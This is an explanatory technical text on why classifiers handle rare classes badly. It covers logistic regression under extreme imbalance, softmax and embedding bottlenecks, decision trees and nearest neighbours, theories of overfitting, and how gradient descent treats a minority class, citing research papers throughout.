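A slope of zero satisfies both conditions for the smallest loss whenever the two classes have the same average, at any ratio, so rarity isn't the cause, and neither balancing the data nor collecting more of it would help. The model also ranks some rare items badly when the clusters are uneven. If 70% of the rare items lie around +3 and the rest around −3, their average is 1.2 and the slope is positive. The larger cluster is then at the top of the list and the smaller one at the bottom, below nearly all the common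 items, and the AUROC is 0.69.

Owen expects logistic regression to do best when the rare items form one tight cluster, and worse when they include outliers or fall into well-separated clusters. For separate clusters, he suggests fitting one regression to each and pooling the predictions. In the example, adding x² as a feature would also work, because one threshold on x² is equivalent to two thresholds on x. Both remedies require someone to notice the clusters first.

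### Other losses, same average

Changing the loss has limited benefit. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, extended Owen's result from logistic regression to a broad family of linear classifiers, which differ in how heavily they penalise a rare item with a very low score. As long as this penalty grows more slowly than exponentially, all of them end at the same slope as logistic regression, and that slope again depends on the rare items only through their average.

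With exponential losses, including the one the boosting method AdaBoost uses, the arrangement of the rare class does affect the slope. In their limit, each rare item has a weight of e^(−λβᵀx), where λ between 0 and 1 sets how steep the penalty is, so items that score low get more weight. For the clusters at −3 and +3, the slope is still zero, because at zero all the weights are equal, the weighted rare average is 0, and the equation balances. No model fitted with these losses ranks those items better than chance, because each model still multiplies x by a single number.

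Among all distributions with the same average as the rare items, one is the hardest to tell from the common class, and according to Glasserman and Li, the limiting slope gives the best possible classifier for separating those two. They interpret this as caution about false alarms, and predict that under heavy imbalance logistic regression should do relatively well when few false alarms are allowed and relatively badly when recall has to be high. Their tests on mortgage default data from the American company Freddie Mac agreed with the prediction.

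Two other choices bring the slope to zero. If the loss counts errors at a fixed cut-off, with a fixed amount added for each kind of error, the best slope is exactly zero once there are enough common items. A penalty on large weights, a common guard against overfitting, drives the slope to zero as imbalance grows, according to work by Li, Bellotti and Adams that Glasserman and Li cite.

### Classes that can never be the top prediction

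Neural networks are not limited to a straight boundary, because their earlier layers compute new features, which could include something like x². The last step, though, is usually linear again. For a problem with many classes, the *output layer* gives each class c its own weight vector w_c and intercept b_c, and computes the score w_cᵀx + b_c from the same features x. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the top prediction. Language models work this way. Their classes are the tens of thousands of words and word fragments, or *tokens*, that might come next in a text, and most of these are rare.

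Each class now has its own weights, but all classes share one feature space, and a class may not have the highest score anywhere in it. Suppose a model has one feature x, no intercepts, and three classes with weights −1, 0.2 and 1. The scores are −x, 0.2x and x. The third class scores highest for positive x, the first for negative x, and all three tie at zero. The middle class never scores strictly highest because its weight is a weighted average of the other two, 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1. Its score is therefore the same weighted average of their scores, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

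The same argument works in any number of dimensions. The *convex hull* of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A class whose weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the other classes' weight vectors can never be the top prediction.

The predicted probability of such a class may still be useful for ranking. In the example, the middle class's probability peaks at 34%, when x is about 0.2, and falls on both sides. If the class's items lie around 0.2, sorting by that probability puts them near the top of the list, though a program that reports only the top prediction would never output the class.

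An intercept can also let the middle class win. With an intercept of 0.5, it wins for x between −0.42 and 0.63, but with an intercept of zero or less it wins nowhere. Training tends to lower the intercepts of rare classes, as in Owen's limit, so a rare class is the least likely to have a high enough intercept. The region that an intercept opens is also bounded, and the earlier layers may never produce features inside it.

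Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) applied this geometry to language models in *Stolen Probability*, arguing that some words take probability from others merely because of where their vectors lie. They found the effect in small models, and it faded as the number of features rose to 200. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) then checked released models in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. For each token, they searched for an input that made it the top prediction. Where the search failed, they used linear programming to prove that no such input existed.

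None of the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had an unpredictable token. Of 143 translation models, 13 did, all from one collection of 32 models with 512 features. The affected tokens were nearly all single characters and fragments of garbled text. Only two were word stems, and both were rare because the tokenizer usually split those words differently. So the unpredictable tokens were rare classes, as expected, but being unable to predict them did little harm. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) later used the same code and found no unpredictable word in either of the two transformer language models it checked.

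These low counts have a geometric explanation. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that random points in high dimensions are likely to all be corners of their convex hull, even when they greatly outnumber the dimensions. Grivas and colleagues expected no hidden class among 10,000 random weight vectors with more than about 30 features. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) go further and prove that even a random output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large set of the most likely tokens.

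A narrow output layer does restrict which orderings and combinations of classes a model can produce. In a random example by Finlayson and colleagues with seven classes and three features, only 352 of the 5,040 possible orderings can occur. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez (2023) show in *Taming the Sigmoid Bottleneck* that this matters when an item can have several labels at once. With three labels, two features and no intercepts, only six of the eight combinations are possible, and the share shrinks exponentially as labels outnumber features. On hospital records with 8,921 possible clinical codes, a model with 50 features could not predict one combination of seven codes that occurs in the test data, whatever the patient's notes said. A rare combination is itself a rare class, and a model may be unable to predict it even if it can predict each code alone. The paper's remedy is an output layer built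 from a fixed pattern of waves, which guarantees that every combination of up to k labels is possible if there are at least 2k + 1 features. No record in the hospital data has more than 80 codes, so 161 features are enough.

Search by *embedding*, which represents queries and documents as vectors and returns the closest matches, has a similar limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show that the number of dimensions limits the ranking itself, because it caps how many different sets of documents can ever be the top results. Leading models failed on a simple test the researchers built around this cap.

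A model may fail to learn a class even when its shape leaves room for it. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two features are enough to make any token the top prediction in its proper context, because the weight vectors can be placed around a circle so that each is a corner of the polygon they form. They then trained a network with 576 features on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol. With 16,384 symbols, it learned the rule. With 131,072, it produced gibberish at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol had occurred about 300 times in training. They attribute the failure to the narrow output layer, which blocks most of the error signal from reaching the earlier layers. All symbols in that language were equally common. When some classes are rarer than others, training can also squeeze the weight vectors of the rare ones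 together.

### Models that draw small regions

A decision tree splits the data by one feature at a time ("is x above 3.26?"), splits each part again, and labels each final group, or *leaf*, with its majority class, so it doesn't have to fit one slope to all the data. Two splits are enough for the clusters at −3 and +3. Owen notes that replacing all the rare items with their average, which barely changed logistic regression, would usually change a tree a great deal.

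A leaf or rule that covers few training items is called a *small disjunct*. Weiss reports in *Mining with Rare Cases* that small disjuncts have much higher error rates than large ones. In the most thorough study he cites, of classifiers trained on 30 real datasets, small disjuncts caused most of the errors. Deleting them makes performance worse, because together they cover a substantial share of all items.

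Settings meant to keep trees simple often remove the leaves that predict the rare class. Suppose the training set has 10,000 items, 100 of them rare and split evenly between the two clusters. Beyond 3.26 on the right there are on average 20 rare items and 5 common ones, so the best leaf holds 25 items. If the software requires at least 100 items per leaf, the split has to move left to about 2.5, and the leaf then holds 35 rare items and 65 common ones. Because most of its items are common, the tree labels nothing as rare. The leaf's score is still 0.35, against a base rate of 0.01, so the tree ranks its items near the top. A limit on leaf size can therefore stop a tree from labeling anything as rare while leaving most of its ranking intact.

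Weiss gives two more reasons why trees miss small regions. The usual measures for choosing a split give a higher score to one that makes most of the data slightly purer than to one that isolates a small, very pure group. The algorithm also tests one feature at a time, so it may never make the first split toward a region that only a combination of conditions identifies.

Attempts to protect small disjuncts have had mixed results. Holte and colleagues changed a rule-learning program so that rules covering few items had to be as specific as possible. Those rules became more accurate, but the items they no longer covered were then classified by the large rules, which got them wrong even more often. Overall accuracy fell.

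Under the nearest-neighbour rule, even a single rare training item has a small region around it, so the rule can make room for classes that an output layer leaves without any. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* suggests that a language model combined with such a lookup could give any word the highest probability, if the current context is close enough to a stored one. However, the rule has a high error rate wherever common items dominate. The standard fix is to let the k closest items vote, but this removes small regions. If a patch contains only three rare training items, a vote among the seven closest items labels even a new item in the middle of the patch as common. At best, three of the seven votes are rare, which is again enough to rank the item highly but too few to label it rare.

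More data fixes this failure. With a hundred times as many items in the same proportions, the patch holds 300 rare examples, and a vote of the seven nearest neighbors can find it. More data does not help logistic regression on the two clusters. Without more data, three rare items in a patch may be a real exception or three labeling mistakes. Pruning cuts back branches that rest on little evidence, so it removes both.

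## Why does overfitting harm the rare class most?

A model *overfits* when it adapts to chance features of its training items, such as random noise in the measurements, that new items do not share. It then performs better on the training set than on new data. When the classes are unequal in size, this drop in performance is usually larger for the rare class, partly because the model has few rare items to learn from and partly because the chance features of a small class are easy to fit.

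### The count that limits learning

When the base rate is fixed, the typical error in a logistic regression's slope shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training items. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves that when the rare class's share of the data approaches zero as the data set grows, the error shrinks as 1/√n₁, where n₁ is the number of rare items. Wang's simulation has one feature, normally distributed around 0 for common items and around 1 for rare ones, so the true slope is 1. The last column of the table gives the error expected if it depended on the total number of items instead.

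| Items in total | Rare items | Typical error of the slope | Error if the total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.11 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.08 | 0.008 |

The data set grew a thousandfold and the error fell by a factor of three, which is about the drop expected from eight times as many rare items. This agrees with Owen's limit, where the slope depends on the rare items only through their average. The average of n₁ items with unit spread has a standard error of 1/√n₁, which is 0.22, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.08 for 20, 40, 80 and 160 items. These values are very close to the errors in the table.

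Most of the common items can therefore be discarded. Wang proves that discarding them does not reduce the precision of the estimates in the limit, provided that the remaining common items still far outnumber the rare ones. In a simulation with 100,000 items, about 400 of them rare, keeping a tenth of the common items gave almost the same precision as keeping all of them, but keeping only about 400 reduced it. If the features have little effect, Wang's formula multiplies the variance of the estimated slope by 1 + 1/k, where k is the number of common items kept per rare item. Keeping equal numbers therefore doubles the variance, while keeping twenty common items per rare item raises it by 5%. Copying rare items adds no information, and if the number of copies is random, it can raise the variance by up to 25% because some rare items arbitrarily count more than others.

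Juba and Le (2019), in *Precision-Recall versus Accuracy and the Role of Large Data Sets*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming logistic regression. Let ε be the larger of two shortfalls, one minus precision and one minus recall. They prove that whenever precision exceeds one half,

$$\pi\,\varepsilon \;\le\; \text{error rate} \;\le\; 3\,\pi\,\varepsilon$$

At a base rate π of 1%, a classifier with 90% precision and 90% recall has an error rate below 0.3%, while one that labels every item as common has an error rate of only 1%. High precision and recall on a rare class therefore require extremely high accuracy, and standard learning theory gives the number of examples needed to reach it. That number grows in proportion to 1/π, so a class ten times rarer needs ten times as many examples, which on average contain the same number of rare ones.

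Juba and Le warn against reading this as a rule about rare items alone, because ruling out classifiers with too many false alarms takes a great many common items. The detector in the first example, with 100 rare items in a million, needed a false-positive rate of 0.009%. A classifier with ten times that rate would still raise no false alarm on 1,000 common items about 40% of the time, so a test of that size could easily miss the difference. The apparent conflict with Wang comes from different assumptions. Wang takes the logistic model to be correct, so a moderate number of common items is enough to determine the boundary everywhere, while Juba and Le allow any family of classifiers and the least favourable data. *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning* (2026) is closer to Juba and Le, since it finds that when common items are discarded to balance the classes, the number left governs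 how good a guarantee the theory can give.

Juba and Le also trained four standard classifiers on four data sets, once on a small part of the data and once on at least eight times as much. Precision and recall both rose in all 16 combinations, while the usual corrections for imbalance seldom raised both on the small sets. On the largest data set, which came from drug discovery, the nearest-neighbour method went from 48% precision and 46% recall with 50,000 training items to 95% and 64% with 950,000. The larger sets had more items of both classes, so the experiment supports collecting more data but can't show how much of the gain came from the added rare items.

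### Two clouds and a margin

A model can classify every rare training item correctly and then miss most of the new ones. Having few rare examples makes any estimate noisy, but that alone doesn't explain this failure. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, work it out exactly for a simple case. Each class is a round normal cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of d features, and the two centres lie a distance 2m apart. The theory covers training sets in which the number of items n is of the same order as d.

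With that many features, a flat boundary can often put every training item on its correct side. Logistic regression then has no best slope, because larger weights always lower the loss. But as training continues, the direction of its weights approaches that of the *maximum-margin classifier*, also known as a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training items. That distance is the *margin*, κ. An item's score is its distance from the boundary, positive on the side labeled rare and negative on the other.

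For new items, the scores of each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves have the centres

$$\text{rare: } \rho m + b \qquad\qquad \text{common: } -\rho m + b$$

where b is the intercept and ρ is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and the line through the two cloud centres. A value of 1 means that the model has found the right direction, and 0 means that it has learned nothing about it.

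The scores of the training items follow the same two curves with one change. No training item may lie closer to the boundary than κ, so the tail that would have fallen short of the margin, or on the wrong side of the boundary, piles up exactly at κ. If G is a standard normal variable, a rare training item's score behaves like

$$\max(\kappa,\; \rho m + b + G)$$

and the common class is the mirror image. The overlap of the two bell curves, which produces errors on new data, is invisible in the training set.

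Lyu and colleagues simulated 10,000 training items, 15% of them rare, with 4,000 features and m = 1.75. The histogram of training scores matched the cut-off curves, and more than half of the rare class's curve was at the margin. The table gives the solution of their equations for this simulation and for the same set-up with 2% rare items. The "best possible" classifier is the Bayes classifier.

| | 15% rare | 2% rare |
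|---|---|---|
| Alignment ρ of the learned direction | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Rare training items pushed to the margin | 61% | 99.9% |
| Common training items pushed to the margin | 18% | 13% |
| Rare training items missed | 0% | 0% |
| New rare items missed | 25% | 88% |
| New rare items missed by the best possible classifier | 10% | 26% |
| New common items wrongly flagged | 3.1% | 0.09% |
| AUROC on new items (best possible 0.993) | 0.96 | 0.92 |

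When 2% of items belong to the rare class, the model trains on 200 rare examples and labels all of them correctly, but it finds only 12% of new rare items. Overfitting harms its ranking of items much less than its labels.

### The shared budget

Training scores can differ from test scores because each training item has its own random deviations in 4,000 features. Adding a small multiple of one item's deviations to the weights raises that item's score considerably and hardly changes the other items' scores, so the model can move individual training items to the correct side of the decision boundary. This part of the weights doesn't help classify new items.

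There is a limit to how much of this a model can do. The weights have a total length of 1, and whatever goes into fitting noise is lost to the true direction. Lyu and colleagues prove that the average squared push, taken over all training items of both classes, cannot exceed

$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{d}{n}$$

The d/n part, called the "overfitting budget", grows with the number of features per training item and disappears when n is much greater than d.

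Both classes share one budget, which is averaged over all items. When 15% of the items are rare, moving every common item by one unit uses up 0.85, and moving every rare item by one unit uses up only 0.15. To make the margin as wide as possible, the classifier therefore places its boundary so that rare items need to be pushed farther than common ones. At the optimum, the pushes on the two sides add up to the same total, so the average push per item is inversely proportional to the size of the class. On average, a rare training item moves 5.7 times as far as a common one when the rare share is 15%, and 49 times as far when it is 2%. The rare class takes about 60% of the budget in the first case and 80% in the second.

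Training pushes the scores of the rare items in the training set towards the correct side of the boundary, but it does not do this for new rare items. When 2% of items are rare, the scores of new rare items form a bell curve centred at −1.2, which is on the common side of the boundary, so the classifier labels most of them as common.

In these two cases, overfitting harms the rare class by damaging the direction that the model learns. Given that direction, the boundary is close to where it should be for making the fewest errors. The least-error intercept would be −0.69 in the 15% case and −2.00 in the 2% case, and the maximum-margin classifier has −0.60 and −2.15. A poor direction brings the score curves of the two classes closer together, so even the least-error rule finds fewer rare items. In the 2% case, the best possible classifier makes about 73 errors on 10,000 new items, the trained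 one makes about 185, and labelling everything common makes 200. The trained classifier has therefore lost nearly all of the advantage over the trivial one, and most of its extra errors are missed rare items.

### Cells, photographs and film reviews

Real data don't come as round normal clouds, so Lyu and colleagues checked the shape of the scores on three other data sets. In each they trained only a linear classifier on fixed features:

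| Items | Features | Training items | Rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | activity of 2,000 genes | 953 | one type of immune cell, 20% |
| Photographs of dogs and deer | 512, from an image network | 555 | deer, 10% |
| Film reviews | 768, from the language model BERT | 6,377 | negative reviews, 2% |

In all three data sets, a pair of cut-off bell curves fitted the training scores, and the classifier did worse on new items of the rare class than on new items of the common class. This is good evidence that the mechanism occurs outside the simulation. But it is a comparison of shapes on data sets with roughly 55 to 190 rare training items each, and it does not test how well the theory predicts the size of the loss.

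When there are too many items for a flat boundary to separate, the training scores no longer have a sharp cut-off. Logistic regression then has a finite best slope, and overfitting distorts the training scores more smoothly. The distortion is negligible when n is much greater than d, and it approaches the cut-off shape as n falls towards the point where the classes become separable.

### What a wider margin for the rare class can do

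A common remedy is to demand a margin for rare items that is τ times as wide as the one for common items. Lyu and colleagues prove that this leaves the direction of the boundary exactly as it was. Only the intercept changes:

$$b(\tau) = b(1) + \frac{\tau-1}{\tau+1}\,\kappa(1)$$

A wider margin for the rare class shifts the decision boundary towards the common class without rotating it, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold and does not change the ranking.

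For labels, the difference can be large. In the 15% case, a ratio of about 4.4 makes the two error rates equal, at 10.3% each. This more than halves the share of rare items missed, but the false-positive rate more than triples, so total errors on 10,000 new items rise from about 640 to 1,030. Lyu and colleagues judge the result by the *balanced error*, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, which this choice of τ minimizes. That measure is right only if missing a given percentage of rare items is as bad as falsely flagging the same percentage of common ones.

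Whether this works at all depends on how far apart the classes are. To find the conditions, Lyu and colleagues let the number of features and the training set grow while the base rate falls and the classes move apart. Their conditions are easier to read in terms of r, the number of features per rare training item, and s = m², the strength of the signal.

If r is far smaller than s, both error rates go to zero with equal margins. If r is well above s but well below s², a classifier with equal margins misses almost every rare item and flags almost no common ones, but a margin ratio τ well above r/s and well below √r brings both error rates to zero. If r is far larger than s², the balanced error is at least one half for every τ, which is no better than guessing.

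A rough calculation explains the boundary at s². When the rare class is very small, the learned direction runs approximately from the average of the common items to the average of the rare ones. The rare average differs from its true centre by a random error whose squared length is r, which is d divided by the number of rare items. If this error is much longer than the true distance between the two class centres, the direction is mostly noise, and the distance between the two score curves is proportional to s/√r. That distance grows without limit if s² is much greater than r and vanishes if s² is much smaller.

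In the middle case, the ranking is therefore nearly perfect but the predicted labels are useless, and changing the threshold fixes them. In the last case, the ranking is close to random. The number of rare items determines which case applies, but fewer are needed when the signal is stronger. Doubling the signal strength s cuts the number needed to avoid the last case to about a quarter.

### One population with an edge

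Lyu and colleagues assume that rare and common items come from two different populations. Pezzicoli, Ros and colleagues (2025), in *Class Imbalance in Anomaly Detection*, point out that many searches involve a single population. Two animal species in an ecosystem are two populations, and a sampler can collect them in any proportion. The parts of a power grid are one population, in which an unknown rule determines which few extreme parts will cause a failure and how rare they are. Most exact theory, including *Restoring balance* (2024), describes mixtures of populations.

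Pezzicoli and colleagues model the single population as a normal distribution over N features, centred on zero. An item is rare if it lies beyond a flat boundary, whose distance from the centre sets the base rate. At a distance of 0.6 standard deviations 27% of the items are rare, at 2 about 2%, and at 5 about 3 in 10 million. A linear classifier has to recover the boundary's direction and its distance, the *offset*, from αN labelled examples. Training minimises the number of errors but includes random noise, as ordinary network training does with small batches. They solve the model exactly for very large N with a method from statistical physics.

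In this model, a point is rare if it lies beyond the boundary and common otherwise, so the likelihood ratio is infinite on one side and zero on the other. The best possible classifier therefore makes no errors at any base rate. If a trained model labels every point common, the failure is entirely due to training.

On a skewed training set, the model tends to label nearly everything as the majority class. If 2% of the training items are rare, a classifier whose boundary lies far outside the data cloud labels everything common and is wrong on only 2% of items, whichever way the boundary faces. A classifier with fewer errors has to face in roughly the right direction, and in many dimensions hardly any directions qualify. With 100 features, fewer than one random direction in a million has an alignment of 0.5 or more with the right one. Training noise moves the model among solutions of similar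 quality, so it nearly always ends up in the enormous set of solutions that are almost as good but label everything common. It learns a large offset that matches the training mix and next to nothing about the direction. Likewise, when the training set is 90% rare, the model labels nearly everything rare.

The lazy solution of always predicting the same class makes more errors as the training set becomes more balanced. At 50% it is wrong on half of the items, so the model has to learn the direction that separates the classes. More noise during training strengthens the pull towards the lazy solution. Pezzicoli and colleagues find that results hardly change below a certain noise level and deteriorate quickly above it, which in practice favours smaller learning rates or larger batches when the classes are skewed.

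### The best share of rare items

In these calculations, with 1.1 training items per feature, alignment was best when slightly more than 50% of the training items were rare, and this held for base rates from 7% down to 3 in 10 million. With 8 items per feature, it was best at about 45%. Training at the natural base rate was never the best choice, and a 50% share in general wasn't either.

Rare items are more informative than common ones because they lie closer to the boundary. If the boundary is 3 standard deviations out, the average rare item is only 0.28 beyond it, while the average common item is 3 short of it. This is a reason to include more rare items in the training set. But doing so leaves almost no training items in the wide gap between the two groups, so many wrong boundaries fit through it without error. Adding common items helps fill the gap. When the calculation gives the model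 the true offset in advance, the gap no longer causes this problem, and the best training set consists only of rare items.

The balance between the two depends on the number of items per feature, the noise and the base rate. As the amount of data or the base rate increases, the best share of rare items can move first in one direction and then in the other, so Pezzicoli and colleagues advise tuning it. *Partial Resampling of Imbalanced Data* (2022) reports experiments in which full balancing was rarely best and a share of 41% to 44% rare items often was.

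Accuracy is a misleading measure for tuning because, on a test set with the natural mix, it favours models trained with few rare items (the accuracy paradox). Balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error, followed the alignment most closely. In simulated training runs, AUROC barely reacted to the training mix, as one would expect if skewed training mainly shifts the offset.

These figures apply to someone who can choose which items to collect or label, because the calculations hold the total number of training items fixed and raise the share of rare items by adding new ones. A person who has 50 rare items and cannot get more can raise the share only by discarding common items or giving the rare ones more weight. Pezzicoli and colleagues say that their results cover reweighting and resampling equally, but Wang's analysis shows that a second copy of a rare item helps less than a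 new one.

The experiments support the general claim more than they support the calculated values. A simulation with 5,000 features and ordinary network training again worked best with a rare-class share other than 50%. Results on a standard set of small photographs, with aeroplanes as the rare class, pointed the same way, but Pezzicoli and colleagues regard them as inconclusive. Their third test used BTAD, an anomaly-detection image set, with 300 training images, 50 of them anomalous. The best share was between 10% and 30%, well below any in the calculations, and giving the rare class more weight in the loss lowered balanced accuracy. The unaltered mix, at 17%, was already in that range. This is weak evidence for any particular share, because there were only 100 test images and the range was chosen partly by how much the model overfitted.

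It is also hard to tell from data whether normal and anomalous items form a single population or two separate clouds. Pezzicoli and colleagues plotted 30 summary features of the images in two such sets and found that the classes overlapped strongly on most of them, which they take as support for a single population. But two separate clouds can also overlap strongly on each feature. If their centres are 3.5 standard deviations apart, as in the simulation by Lyu and colleagues, and the difference is spread evenly over 30 features, the classes differ by only 0.64 standard deviations on each.

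### Fixed features

Both theories assume that a flat boundary is the right shape, so neither covers a rare class that lies on two sides of the common one. The proofs by Lyu and colleagues also require the data to have the same spread in every direction. They offer conjectures for unequal spreads and for more than two classes, supported in the three-class case by simulations and tests on photographs that show a similar cut-off. Pezzicoli and colleagues describe where training ends up after a long time but say little about how it gets there.

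Lyu and colleagues' largest omission is that they keep the features fixed. A neural network trained on imbalanced data also learns its features from that data, a case they leave to future work. Their photograph experiment does not cover it either, because the image network had already learned its 512 features from 50,000 pictures in which dogs and deer were equally common. Deer became rare only when the last layer was trained.

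## What happens to a rare class while a neural network trains?

A neural network learns its features and its boundary together by *gradient descent*. Training starts from random weights, and each step computes the *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A rare class supplies only a small part of the gradient, and the first steps often make the network worse at recognising it.

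### Two pulls on the same weights

Let z be the log odds that the network gives an item. The item's log loss changes with z at the rate s − y, where s is its score and y its label (1 for rare, 0 for common). The gradient over n training items therefore splits into one part for each class:

$$\nabla L = g_0 + g_1 \qquad g_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{common}} s_j\,\nabla z_j \qquad g_1 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{rare}} (1-s_i)\,\nabla z_i$$

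Here ∇z lists how much an item's log odds respond to each weight. A step of size η subtracts η(g₀ + g₁) from the weights. If the step is small, the rare class's part of the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_1 \approx -\eta\; g_1\cdot(g_0+g_1) = -\eta\,\lVert g_1\rVert^2\,(1 + C\cos\alpha)$$

where C is the length of g₀ divided by the length of g₁, and α is the angle between them. The rare class's loss falls only if the total gradient points partly along the rare class's own gradient, which requires cos α > −1/C.

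With balanced classes, C is about 1, and any angle below 180 degrees will do. In an untrained network every item scores roughly 0.5, so C is close to the ratio of common to rare items. At a ratio of 60 to 1, the angle has to be below 91 degrees. The two classes are bound to conflict to some extent, because the network's final intercept shifts every item's log odds by the same amount, and common items pull it down while rare items pull it up.

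Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, prove that ordinary gradient descent cannot guarantee that the loss falls for each class, even when the loss is bowl-shaped. They call the result the "minority initial drop". In their main experiment, which had 60 common items for each rare one, recall on the common class rose to 100% within the first pass through the data, while recall on the rare class fell to zero. The drop also appeared with other networks and data sets, including some with many classes.

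### The best constant comes first

The early steps mostly shift the scores of all items together towards the base rate π, the single score that minimises average log loss. Suppose π is 1%. Moving every score from 0.5 to 0.01 cuts the average loss by 92%, from 0.693 to 0.056, without using the features at all. But it raises the average loss of a rare item from 0.69 to 4.6.

Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied this phase in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. Their image networks first gave nearly the same output for every image, close to the average of the training labels, and only later told the images apart. People who learned a similar task over three days also relied on the overall frequencies at first. For linear networks with intercepts, Rubruck and colleagues prove that this constant output must come first. The proof assumes that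 every item has the same total similarity to the others, in both features and labels. Classes of unequal size break this assumption, so the evidence for rare classes comes from the experiments, where the pattern also appeared on ordinary image collections that do not meet the assumption.

Once every score equals π, the two classes pull equally hard. There are n(1−π) common items with a weight of π each and nπ rare items with a weight of 1−π each, and both products are nπ(1−π). The pulls on the intercept cancel, and the gradient for the other weights is

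$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big(\overline{\nabla z}_{\text{common}} - \overline{\nabla z}_{\text{rare}}\big)$$

where the bars are averages over each class. At a base rate of 1% the factor in front is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for balanced classes. The signal that separates the classes is about 25 times weaker, so the network can stay near the constant for a long time. Anyone who stops training there has a model that labels everything common and barely ranks the items either.

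### Equal steps for each class

Francazi and colleagues tested a remedy that goes back to a 1993 paper by Anand and colleagues. They divide each class's gradient by its own length before adding the two, so that C is always 1:

$$\text{step} = -\eta\left(\frac{g_0}{\lVert g_0\rVert}+\frac{g_1}{\lVert g_1\rVert}\right)$$

When each class's gradient is normalised, small enough steps reduce both classes' losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. In the 60-to-1 experiment, the drop disappeared. After about 200 passes through the data, the normalised version had beaten the best result that ordinary descent reached in 3,500. The test data were balanced, which favours a method that gives the classes equal influence. Ordinary descent on log loss settles where the average training score equals π. The normalised version need not settle there, so its scores are no longer estimates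 of probability at the natural base rate.

Most networks train on small random batches, where normalising each class's gradient is not enough. With a class imbalance of 60 to 1, a batch of 128 items contains about two rare ones. Their average gradient is a poor estimate of the direction that would help the whole rare class, and rescaling it does not correct the direction. Francazi and colleagues calculate that a class's normalised gradient falls short of its proper direction by an amount inversely proportional to the number of items from that class in the batch. At the start of training, the shortfall is therefore about 60 times larger for the rare class.

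Francazi and colleagues checked this explanation by enlarging the rare class's step to make up for the shortfall, and the drop disappeared. Putting equal numbers from each class in every batch also removed the drop, and this method was simpler and worked better. Adding normalisation to balanced batches helped on some data sets but not others. They conclude that unequal gradients cause the drop, and that rarity is one source of unequal gradients. A class that is hard to learn for other reasons could suffer in the same way.

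### How long the rare class has to wait

After the drop, the network usually learns the rare training items. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports that deep networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but fitted the rare class later than the common one. But on one set of network-attack records with an imbalance of 110 to 1, the network learned both classes at the same pace and did well on new items of both.

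How long a network takes to learn a rare class also depends on which classes it must be told apart from. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small image network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. It could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. In their simplified model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to how much of the variation in the labels it accounts for. The model predicts that separating the rare classes from each other takes √R times as long as separating the common ones, where R is the imbalance ratio. For a ratio of 10, the predicted factor is 3.2, compared with about 4.6 in the real network. Weighting the loss evens out these speeds early in training, but in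 the model it doesn't change the end state.

Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, explain the delay by comparing two losses, the full one and the one that leaves out the rare class. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The gradient and the curvature of the rare class's loss must stay below a small number τ.
- Wherever the common class's loss is nearly flat, it must curve with a strength of at least δ in every direction.
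- τ must be well below δ, at most an eighth of it.

Every stationary point of the full loss then lies within 4τ/δ of a stationary point of the common class's loss alone. A step that lowers the full loss also lowers the common class's loss, except within 2τ/δ of one of these common-class stationary points. Training on all the data therefore also trains the common class along nearly the whole path, and the rare class's contribution is confined to a tiny region near the end.

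The condition on curvature is hard to meet because a network with more weights than it needs has directions in which the loss does not change. A penalty on large weights gives these directions some curvature, but only about as much as the strength of the penalty, so τ has to be even smaller.

Bachoc and colleagues also give minimum times for a path that passes through the solution that ignores the rare class. With Λ the largest curvature along the way and D the starting distance from the final solution, the path needs

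$$t_{\text{common only}} \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{\delta D}{4\tau} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{catch-up}} \ge \frac{1}{\Lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The second stage lasts until the remaining gap has shrunk to a fraction ε of its starting size. In a one-weight example with a step size of 0.01, the first stage takes about 525 steps when the rare class has a hundredth of the common class's influence, and about 990 when it has a ten-thousandth. Closing 99% of the remaining gap takes roughly 460 more steps.

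Training can be slow when it goes through a solution that ignores the rare class. Bachoc and colleagues tested this on a two-class photograph task with about 3% rare items. The solution that ignored the rare class differed from the full solution by only 0.6% of the length of the weight vector. A run that went through it took 600 passes over the data to classify 99% of the rare training images correctly, while a run from a random start took 140. A user who stopped when overall accuracy reached 99% would have quit after 100 passes.

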